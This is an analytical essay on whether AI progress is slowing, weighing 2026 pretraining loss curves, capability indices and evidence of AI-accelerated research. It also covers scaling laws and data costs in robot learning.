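Nobody knows what those abilities will be, because they can't be predicted from the curve. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems in mathematics for over a year when, at a loss of about 0.76, they suddenly began solving one after another. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is a gap in both Dettmers's argument and the case for scaling, because diminishing returns in loss don't imply diminishing returns in what a model can do.

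### Why the loss fell so fast

Part of the pattern may simply come from how OpenAI measured it. Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes OpenAI admits the test set is small.

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and may not have corrected for the change. A tokenizer that cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, for example, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.86 on the old scale. Progress in 2023 and 2024 would then have been faster than it looks. But this would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

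The choice of test also matters. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, lists the share of code in the training data among the dull details that can still bring gains. A larger share of code would lower the loss on this test even without improving the model's predictions of other kinds of text.

A forum author offers a less dramatic explanation than a new era of discovery. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem:

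1. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model with the code name Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is close to the break in METR's graph.
2. During those two years, OpenAI kept adding computing power that its pretraining runs did not use.
3. About five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for a few overlapping runs of increasing size.

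On gw's account, the steep fall returned the loss to where steady progress would have taken it. The averages fit this fairly well. From GPT-4 to the unreleased model of November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.05 a year, roughly twice METR's slower rate and a third of its faster one. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the saved research and spare compute.

Better methods are another explanation, and AI may have helped to find them. According to 虎嗅网, some OpenAI researchers said that important ideas for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra came from discussions with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher got an algorithm to work only after making changes that Codex had suggested. These accounts show that AI contributed, but not how much time it saved.

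### Anthropic's curve and what loss misses

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes a loss curve for the company's models going back to the first Claude model of 2023. Like the other company, Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so the slopes of their curves can be compared but the loss values cannot.

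METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This supports gw's explanation, because a company that never stopped improving its pretraining had less to catch up on. Anthropic's curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model has a much lower loss and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

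Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits for loss and not go beyond them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan sees three drawbacks. Loss misses the gains from RL, companies can shift the number by changing how they train or format the test, and a limit would push them toward more RL, which may be riskier. His figures for the first point use a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the scale that merges many benchmarks:

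| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. Better pretraining also helped, since GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, but it helped less than RL did in those years. OpenAI's models therefore kept becoming more capable even when its pretraining plateaued.

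The steep fall of 2026 is puzzling for the opposite reason, because neither ECI nor METR's own index, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), shows a matching break that year. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports an explanation that three of the METR researchers suggested on 5 December. In their account, models differ both in how well they predict each token and in how well they use many tokens to work through a problem. The benchmarks let a model write as much as it needs, so a gain in either ability raises its score.

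From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's models mostly got better at using many tokens, which hardly affected their loss. In 2026 they also got much better at predicting each token. The total score could have kept rising steadily if the first kind of progress slowed as the second sped up. METR's researchers present this as a possible explanation in a note that was reviewed less than their reports. It fits an OpenAI study of 10 November, which found that models with lower loss can do more complex reasoning without writing out the steps.

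### How much came from compute

The records list each model's loss and release date but not its training compute. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP. Without that, the scaling laws can only give a range. Cotra and colleagues point out that if compute grows steadily, the standard laws predict that loss will fall more slowly over time. A sudden jump in compute could still make loss fall steeply.

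The jump needed to lower the loss from about 0.90 to 0.732 depends on the floor in the scaling law, which nobody has published for OpenAI's test. The table uses two exponents from the controlled experiments, 0.178 from the refit of the Chinchilla data and 0.093 from Gundlach and colleagues:

| Assumed floor | Compute needed, refit | Compute needed, Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times as much | 9 times |
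| 0.5 | 21 times | 350 times |
| 0.6 | 100 times | 6,800 times |

OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. If OpenAI had kept its pretraining runs at their old size and then expanded them 17-fold, the added compute could explain the whole fall under the refit, provided the floor is below about 0.48. With a higher floor or the other exponent, most of the fall would need another cause. Both exponents come from much smaller models trained on other text, so neither result deserves much confidence.

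The evidence for Anthropic is better. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less. That is under five times the estimate for GPT-4, an increase that would take about a year at the industry's usual rate of growth. It is also less than a tenth of the 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the forum projection for the largest pretraining runs of 2026. Most of Anthropic's progress since 2023 must therefore have come from improvements other than bigger runs, such as better data, architectures and training methods. Compute still mattered indirectly, through the experiments that led to those improvements.

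Dettmers's argument requires new ideas to run out as well as scaling, since he considers the transformer close to optimal and expects new ideas in a mature field to overlap with old ones. A year of rapid progress on fairly small training runs contradicts that part of his argument more directly than the same progress on huge runs would have. His argument therefore has a problem even if scaling achieved little in 2026 and the progress came from new ideas.

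Comparing released models can't separate these causes, because a developer changes compute, data, model size and methods at once. Developers also keep models small to save on running costs. Patel and Han write that frontier models train on up to 100 times as much data for their size as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Loss can therefore stay flat despite real progress if each new model is cheaper to run than the last.

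A developer could settle the matter by training one model with its new methods and the old amount of compute, and another with its old methods and the new amount. Davidson has asked companies to publish results from the first of these tests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the smaller step of reporting how developers divide their compute among different uses.

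### Capability scores in 2026

Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly double the earlier rate.

Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau. When he wrote, Gemini 3 Pro led the index with 154 points, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 that month and that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it a week later. The best score rose 20 points in just under a year, as much as it had from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Even if Gemini 3 Pro's true score was about 158, the upper end of its confidence interval, the gain would still exceed the trend of 14 points.

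Dettmers's forecast therefore failed in its first year. The index gave it little support even in 2025, when scores were rising at the usual rate. A pause in the top score would also have been weak evidence of a lasting limit, because GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI, and progress then sped up. The forecast also covers 2027, and that year's results could still be worse.

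The size of a point on the index depends on the statistical model behind it, so a 20-point gain now may not be the same increase in ability as a 20-point gain in 2024. The index's benchmarks also favor certain subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether straight trend lines or several kinds of accelerating curve better predicted later results on four measures. It found that ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests had all sped up. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models.

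The fourth measure, based on the benchmark WeirdML, had not sped up. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their RL on this kind of task, which may explain the result. However, the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change. The three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and RL works best. Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may have been slower.

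### Results that bear on generality

A test that developers could not easily prepare for is better evidence of general ability. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small interactive environments whose rules it has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard setup, according to two of Mowshowitz's reviews that month. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. This gap shows how much a model's performance still depends on the tools around it. The test had also been public for eight months by then, long enough for developers to train on similar puzzles.

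The most striking results were in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community confirmed it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude got ahead of him near the end.

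A month earlier, an internal Claude model had found the core of a new algorithm without any human input, as Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long a basic logic problem takes to solve.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that scaled-up models can only recombine what people already know. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of work, because a computer can check a proof. Forecasters, by contrast, have to weigh incomplete evidence and wait for the answer. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, as Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). In spring 2025 the gap had been about 20 points. None of these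 tests involves physical work, which Dettmers's definition of AGI requires.

### Can AI speed up its own improvement?

Dettmers also argued that AI could not escape the rising cost of progress by improving itself, because it would need the same exponentially growing resources as human researchers. Davidson describes a ratio that makes this claim more precise:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of inputs to AI research)

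Once AI does the research by itself, better algorithms have the same effect as more research effort. If r is above 1, each round of improvement adds more than enough effort to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so progress speeds up even with a fixed number of chips. If r is below 1, new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and progress slows down. Dettmers in effect claims that r is below 1.

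The available figures fall on both sides of that line. Here r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research inputs. If research inputs grow fourfold a year, about as fast as OpenAI's compute did, the 1.9-fold yearly efficiency gain from Patel and Han's small models gives an r of about 0.5. Davidson mentions rumors of tenfold yearly gains inside companies, which would give an r of about 1.7. The rumored figure probably includes some benefit from larger training runs, which would not be available with a fixed number of chips, so the true value of r would be lower.

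Google DeepMind has published evidence that supports Dettmers. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment. It is unusual for a developer to report that extra compute helped produce a better model.

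The company's message had changed about six weeks later, when Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International (November 2026). The two statements may refer to different periods, or he may have meant that AI helped to keep progress on trend. The October report deserves more weight because, unlike the interview, it was backed by measurements.

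OpenAI's figures suggest that its agents are rapidly getting better at research. On tasks that would take a human researcher two to four hours, the share the agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. This share doesn't measure how much research has sped up, because work can still be delayed by waiting for people, long experiments or scarce chips.

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal data to estimate that its models' capability scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR considered help from AI a likely cause but could not rule out others. Outsiders can check little of this, because the report omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to keep it from competitors.

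The size of the speed-up depends on which trend line one fits to the scores. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried other lines and found that the same scores also fit well with a single jump when Mythos, Anthropic's largest type of model, arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. On that reading, part of the gain came from building a bigger model.

In a 2026 comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the forum author nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help is needed to explain the change. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Growth has sped up once at each company, by a similar factor, and coding agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused OpenAI's speedup. Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale RL for reasoning later than OpenAI. If AI is driving the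 improvement, growth at both companies should speed up again, whereas a one-time gain from RL would leave it at the new rate.

Dettmers reports that agents have cut a year of his lab's research to weeks, which is evidence that AI speeds up some AI research. His stronger point was about hardware. All the evidence from the three companies concerns software, where an agent can run an experiment in hours. Designing a memory chip, testing it and building a factory for it take years, and none of these records shows AI shortening that process.

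## Controlled experiments on robot learning and its data

Dettmers's definition of AGI includes physical work, so a machine that can only write proofs and programs would not meet it. He argues that robot learning follows scaling laws very similar to those of language models, and that the data robots need costs too much to collect. Experiments support the claim about scaling laws, although robots improve much more slowly at unfamiliar tasks than at familiar ones. The claim about cost is weaker. Collecting data by steering real robots is expensive, but developers have since trained good robot models mostly on cheaper recordings of people using their hands.

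### How a robot model learns

*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains how recordings from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely, become training data. A computer stores the robot's joint positions and camera images. During training, the model receives one moment of the recording and predicts the next movement. The training program compares the prediction with what the person did and adjusts the model's parameters. This method, called imitation learning, closely resembles pretraining on text, with movements in place of tokens.

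Teleoperation data fits the robot exactly because it comes from the same machine, but every hour of it takes up a robot and a person. Operators usually can't feel what the robot is touching, so they work clumsily. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

Most developers now start from a pretrained network. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023 and built by training a language model that could also process images to output robot actions. Such a vision-language-action model can already recognize a banana or a coaster from its earlier training, so it needs robot data mainly to learn how to move.

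Many developers now train a model in two stages, first on a large and varied collection of recordings, then on a small amount of data for a particular robot and task. Developers can add reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries the task itself and learns from the results. This lets a robot become better than its teachers, which pure imitation rarely does.

### More rooms help more than more repetitions

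Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, tested how a robot's skill at a single task grows with data. They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, which a person can carry between rooms without a robot, and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. In one main task, the robot poured water from a bottle into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it placed a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forward.

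For each task, the researchers collected demonstrations in 32 environments with a different object in each. They trained models on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of these environment-object pairs and tested every model in eight new environments with two new objects in each. Testers ran the models in random order and scored each step of the task.

The gap between the robot's score and a perfect score shrank along a power law, as in language models. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) lists the exponents from this experiment as 0.446 to 0.844, so halving the gap took between 2.3 and 4.7 times as many objects or environments. More demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 32 object-environment pairs, the score leveled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair.

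Lin and colleagues then applied this recipe to two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon. The robots succeeded 87.5% of the time with the towel and 90% with the charger, in environments and with objects that were not in the training data.

Dettmers also argues that the physical world is too complex in its details. For these short tasks, 32 rooms covered enough of that detail to reach about 90% success in new rooms. But the curve fitted to the mouse task predicts that raising the score from 0.93 to 0.99 would take 37 times as many pairs, or 1,191. This prediction is uncertain because each curve has only six points, too few to tell whether some error would remain however much data was added.

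The experiment also shows how much robots gain from other kinds of data. The water-pouring robot scored 0.90 with a vision network already trained on ordinary images, but 0.03 when the same network was trained from scratch. Larger vision networks also helped, but enlarging the part of the model that produces movements did not.

### Scaling laws in 327 papers

Sartor and Thompson collected results from 327 papers on robot models and fitted a separate curve to each experiment that varied data, model size or compute. For data, the formula was

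error rate = (A/D)^α + E

where D is the number of demonstrations, E is a constant offset, and A and α come from the fit. Power laws fitted far better than straight lines. The next table converts the average exponents into the amount of data needed to halve the removable part of the error:

| Experiments | Number | Average α | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 131 | 0.276 | 12 times as much |
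| Familiar tasks | 15 | 0.389 | 6 times |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 27 | 0.155 | 88 times |

Sartor and Thompson base their headline figure of 24 times as much data on the median exponent. Their median exponents for model size and compute imply 56 times the parameters or 736 times the compute.

The difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks matters most for AGI, because a general robot will constantly face tasks it has not practiced. Part of the difference comes from noisy experiments. When Sartor and Thompson excluded the poor fits, halving the error on unfamiliar tasks took about 25 times as much data, which is still four times the increase needed for familiar tasks.

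These results broadly support Dettmers's comparison with language. Sartor and Thompson conclude that robot skills improve faster with scale than language models do, but they compare robots' failure rates with language models' loss, which can fall at very different speeds. They also compare against Kaplan and colleagues' early language exponents, which are much lower than those from the Chinchilla data.

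Reliability is a bigger problem for robots. The best results from each experiment averaged 67% success, but factories and homes often need more than 99%. Cutting the error rate from 33% to 1% at the median exponent would take about ten million times as much data, if the error had no floor. Even at the exponent for familiar tasks, it would take about 8,000 times as much.

These numbers are too uncertain to plan a budget around. Most experiments had only a few data points and varied the amount of data about tenfold, and many tested robots under conditions that overlapped with their training. Sartor and Thompson also excluded the 13% of fits whose exponents fell outside the range from 0 to 1. Still, the survey shows that a developer who relies only on more demonstrations will reach 99% very slowly.

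### Training on half a million hours

Companies have since run much larger experiments. In November 2025, Generalist, an American company that develops models for robots, introduced GEN-0 in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. It had trained the model on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. Models with a billion parameters soon stopped improving as the data grew, while those with six or seven billion kept improving.

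Generalist pretrained versions of its model on different amounts of data, then gave each the same further training on 16 sets of tasks. The models' error in predicting the next movement fell along a power law as pretraining data increased. In blind comparisons on real robots, models with more pretraining also succeeded more often.

Xiaomi found a similar pattern over a smaller range. The experiments in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used models with 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters and between 12.5% and 100% of about 20,000 hours of recordings. The models predicted movements more accurately when they were larger and when they had more data. However, Lin and colleagues warn that accuracy on recorded movements often does not match performance on a real robot. Generalist's robot trials are therefore better evidence than either company's prediction curves.

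In April 2026 Generalist announced GEN-1, which it had pretrained on more than 500,000 hours. It compared three models on the same tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1 needed only about one hour of data from the robot for each task. It folded a box in about 12 seconds, while earlier models took about 34.

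More data can explain only a small part of the rise in success rate from 64% to 99%. At Sartor and Thompson's median exponent, doubling the data would cut the error rate from 36% to about 31%, but GEN-1 cut it to 1%. Generalist also used more compute, better training methods and reinforcement learning. Methods and scale improved together, as they did with language models, so a forecast based on the data curve alone would have been far too pessimistic.

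Generalist's films of long runs give some evidence of how reliable its robots are. GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help. If that run is typical, the robot probably needs help less than once in 600 attempts. It also folded 86 T-shirts in a row, which rules out only a failure rate above about 3.5%. Generalist chose the tasks and the runs, and it acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach 99% on every task it tried.

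### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of how much data robots lack comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025), he writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperation dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At a rate of one year of data per year, robots would need 100,000 years to match the amount of data chatbots have.

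The training data of DeepSeek-V3 gives a similar figure:

1. The model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token.
2. A person who reads 240 words a minute would need about 770 million hours to read them.
3. A year has 8,766 hours, so this would take about 88,000 years without sleep. Images would add more.

Robot datasets have grown quickly since Goldberg wrote. Xiaomi (2026) reports 100,000 hours of pretraining data from more than 1,700 settings, and GEN-1's dataset is the largest with a published size:

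| Dataset | Hours | Years | 100,000 years is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known to Goldberg, August 2025 | about 8,800 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, July 2026 | 100,000 | 11 | 8,800 |
| GEN-0, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | 3,200 |
| GEN-1, April 2026 | 500,000 | 57 | 1,750 |

The comparison favors the newer datasets, because Goldberg counted recordings of robots, while the newer datasets consist mostly or entirely of recordings of people using hand-held or wearable devices. Even so, the gap shrank more than 50-fold in eight months.

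Generalist said in November 2025 that it was adding more than 10,000 hours of data a week. At exactly 10,000 hours a week, reaching 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. If the rate doubled every year, it would take about 11 years.

But robots may not need 100,000 years of data. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, according to Potter, and it was the first model that could do many language tasks without special training. By the same conversion, its text would take about 1,800 years, or 16 million hours, to read. GEN-1's dataset is about a thirtieth that size, and with the rate of collection doubling every year, Generalist would reach 16 million hours in about five years.

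Reading time is also an arbitrary unit. GEN-1.5, Generalist's next model, produces 100 movement commands per second. At that rate, half a million hours contain 180 billion movements, more than half the number of tokens used to train GPT-3. This count makes the gap look too small, because a hand barely moves in a hundredth of a second and most movements repeat the one before. How much a robot can learn from an hour of recordings matters more than either count, and only experiments can measure that.

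Lin and colleagues' results offer a third way to set a target. Their method took about two person-afternoons per task, say ten hours of work, to reach roughly 90% success. If a score of 0.99 takes 37 times as much work, 10,000 equally simple tasks would take about 3.7 million hours. This assumes the robot learns each task separately, so the total would be lower if tasks shared skills. Harder tasks would raise it, perhaps by a lot.

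### What an hour of data costs

Published figures allow a rough estimate of what an hour of teleoperation costs:

1. *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot* puts the price of a standard teleoperation station at $40,000 to $60,000. A $50,000 station that runs 2,000 hours a year for three years costs about $8 an hour.
2. Operators earn about $30 an hour, according to Live in the Future's *It Costs $26.5 Million a Year to Train a Humanoid Robot's Brain* (2026). That brings the total to $38.
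3. If half of the recordings are usable, each useful hour costs about $77.
4. Adding a third for supervision, space and labeling gives about $100.

The half and the third are guesses. Buyers may pay much more. *How to train your robot, over and over* reports that the data company Encord charges up to $1,000 an hour. That price includes a profit, and some customers want precise measurements of force and grip.

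Hand-held devices are cheaper, but the overall saving is proportionally smaller than the saving on equipment because the wage stays the same. *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot* puts the parts for a wearable rig at about $600, roughly a hundredth of the price of a teleoperation station. Lin and colleagues found that about 90% of their recordings were valid, and at that rate the same calculation gives about $45 per useful hour. People also work faster with their own hands than through a robot, so each hour contains more examples.

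| Target | Hand-held, $45 an hour | Teleoperation, $100 | Top price, $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simple tasks (3.7 million hours) | $0.17 billion | $0.37 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Same reading time as GPT-3's text (16 million hours) | $0.7 billion | $1.6 billion | $16 billion |
| Goldberg's 100,000 years (877 million hours) | $39 billion | $88 billion | $877 billion |

Closing Goldberg's whole gap by teleoperation would cost about as much as the world spends on AI chips and data centers in a month. That is a huge sum for the robot industry, because investors put only about $10 billion into robotics in 2026, according to CB Insights figures in the same news story. It would also take nearly 900,000 operators working full-time for a year. Dettmers is therefore right that nobody will collect 100,000 years of data this way soon, but a single well-funded company could collect a GPT-3-sized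 dataset.

Cheaper robots would lower the cost of collecting data only modestly, because the operator's pay makes up most of it. The robot developer Dream Labs, in *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), cites a capable two-armed setup for $2,000. Replacing a $50,000 station with it would lower the cost of equipment and wages from $38 to about $30 an hour. A large saving has to come from data that needs fewer paid hours.

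### Recordings of people

GEN-1 is the best evidence that robots can learn from human hands. Its pretraining included no robot data. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes the wearable pincers, or "data hands", that Generalist gave people to record their small movements and what they saw. Pretraining on such recordings accounts for much of GEN-0's lead over the model without pretraining in the comparison above. Human recordings replaced most of the robot data, but the robots still needed an hour of their own data for each task.

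Xiaomi pretrained a model on 100,000 hours of hand-held recordings, then trained it further on a mixture that included 7,200 hours from robots tidying sofas and sorting shoe cabinets in real homes. At $100 an hour, those 7,200 hours would cost about $720,000, much less than the hand-held recordings.

Plain video could be even cheaper to collect, because people would not have to hold a gripper. A team at the University of Maryland developed HumanEgo, which teaches robots from videos of people doing a task. UMIACS, the university's computing institute, reports an average success rate of 92.5% on four real tasks with 30 minutes of video per task, and 75% with 15 minutes. HumanEgo did 41% better than training on teleoperation data collected in the same amount of time. This contradicts the idea that robots learn best from recordings of robots, at least when collection time is short. Teleoperation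 might catch up with more hours of data, since its recordings match the robot's body exactly.

Nvidia tried the same approach on a larger scale. According to *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot*, Nvidia trained its EgoScale model on 20,854 hours of human video. The researchers converted wrist and finger movements into those of a robot hand with 22 moving joints, then used a small set of matched human and robot recordings to align the two. The video totals about 2.4 years, which is tiny by Goldberg's measure.

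The largest supply of video is on the internet. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, a third of the data gap he describes. But a flat video does not show exactly where the fingers are in space or how hard they press, and Goldberg does not expect computer vision to recover precise movements from it in the foreseeable future. HumanEgo's demonstrators recorded each task for the robot to learn, so its success does not refute him. Ordinary videos may still help teach a model what people do with objects, even if it has to learn the exact movements from other data.

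### Simulation and world models

Sartor and Thompson point out that teleoperation can produce at most 24 hours of data per robot per day, while a simulator can produce more data when given more computing power. If simulators were accurate enough, the cost of robot data would fall along with the cost of computing.

Goldberg says training in simulation already works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but is unreliable for handling objects. Contact depends on tiny deformations and on friction from surface details that are hard to measure. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water.

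Vedder is more optimistic in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*. He expects robot learning to develop as language models did, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning in simulation. In his plan, the simulator only has to improve a model that has already learned about contact from real recordings. Goldberg's objection assumes the simulator must do more than this, though even this is unproven for most manual work.

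*GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, which Generalist published in August 2026, reports that a model could do some tasks on a real robot after being shown a recording of the task made in a simulator. The model had never trained on simulated data. The simulation only had to show it what to do, since it had learned how to handle objects from real recordings. Generalist gives no success rate for tasks shown this way.

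World models instead learn from recordings to predict what will happen next, so nobody has to program the physics. *Flex-π* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 6 billion parameters that predicts future images, three-dimensional shapes and the identity of objects together with the robot's movements. On difficult tasks for two real robot arms, it did up to two to six times as well as the strongest rival models, so the typical gain was smaller. The researchers call the model demonstration-efficient, so the gain comes from learning more from each recording rather than from having more recordings.

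### Data from working robots

Goldberg proposes addressing the data gap by putting robots to work before they are general-purpose. Engineers would combine learned models with traditional methods, such as explicit calculations of how an arm should move, to make a robot reliable at one job. The robot's earnings would then fund its data collection. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years' worth of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages.

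This data costs little extra, and the supply grows with the number of robots. A fleet of 100,000 robots working around the clock would record 100,000 years of data in one year. But the data has limited variety. A robot that sorts packages handles many different boxes but does only one kind of job, and Lin and colleagues found that repetition in the same setting soon stops helping. Goldberg expects such robots to expand gradually into neighboring tasks, as Ambi's did from sorting packages to stacking them.

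Developers would also need less data if robots could share it. Physical Intelligence, another developer of robot models, says that its π0.7 model learned to fold clothes on small, inexpensive arms and then did so on two industrial arms, as MoveTheNeedle.news reports in *Physical Intelligence* (2026). The model had used the industrial arms for other tasks, but its training data had no examples of them folding anything. If such transfer is common, developers will not have to collect a new dataset for every type of robot.

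### How well robots do new tasks

Success rates mean little unless we know what was new to the robot. In the first row of the table below, the robot had practiced the task, and only the room and the object were new. In the other rows, the developers taught the model a task with the amount of data shown.

| Model | What the robot had to learn from | Success | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
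| Lin and colleagues | 1,600 demonstrations, then a new room and object | about 90% | University researchers |
| HumanEgo | 30 minutes of human video | 92.5% | University researchers |
| GEN-1 | One hour of robot data | 99% | Seller |
| GEN-1.5 | Five minutes of demonstrations | 83% | Seller |
| GEN-1.5 | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 59% | Seller |

The tasks differ in difficulty, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. The bottom row is the closest to what a general robot would need. A researcher recorded a task once, such as opening a zipper or taking money out of a wallet, and the model attempted it immediately without any change to its parameters. Generalist had not trained the model to learn this way. In *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, Li (2026) reports that Ted Xiao, a researcher who had worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, called the ability a "holy grail" of robotics and said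 it reminded him of first using GPT-3.

Generalist tested ten short, simple tasks. It did not build its training data around them, but it also did not check whether similar tasks appeared in the 1.9 million scenes it had recorded. The exception was one of the more surprising results. A robot was given five minutes of training data on sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When it received a dustpan instead, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist looked for similar examples in the pretraining data, and the nearest ones bore little resemblance to this.

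Longer jobs remain much harder. If a job consists of five new steps and the robot gets each one right 83% of the time, it completes the job only 39% of the time. At 59% per step, it succeeds 7% of the time. A robot that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better. GEN-1.5 sometimes corrects its mistakes, for example by using its other hand to remove a brick stuck to its fingertips. A robot that got each step right 99% of the time would complete 95% of such jobs, but Generalist has so far reached that level only on tasks for which the robot had its own training data.

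The highest numbers come from companies with a strong interest in good results. Generalist sells access to its models, and Physical Intelligence, in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), invites customers to upload their own data and adapt its models to their robots. Physical Intelligence had no revenue yet in October 2026, but was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). Dream Labs claims that its Dream-1 model can control robots it has never seen on tasks it was never shown. The university experiments are smaller, but they support the main finding that a robot can learn a simple task from recordings of people and do it in places it has never been. They do not yet confirm 99% reliability or learning from one demonstration.

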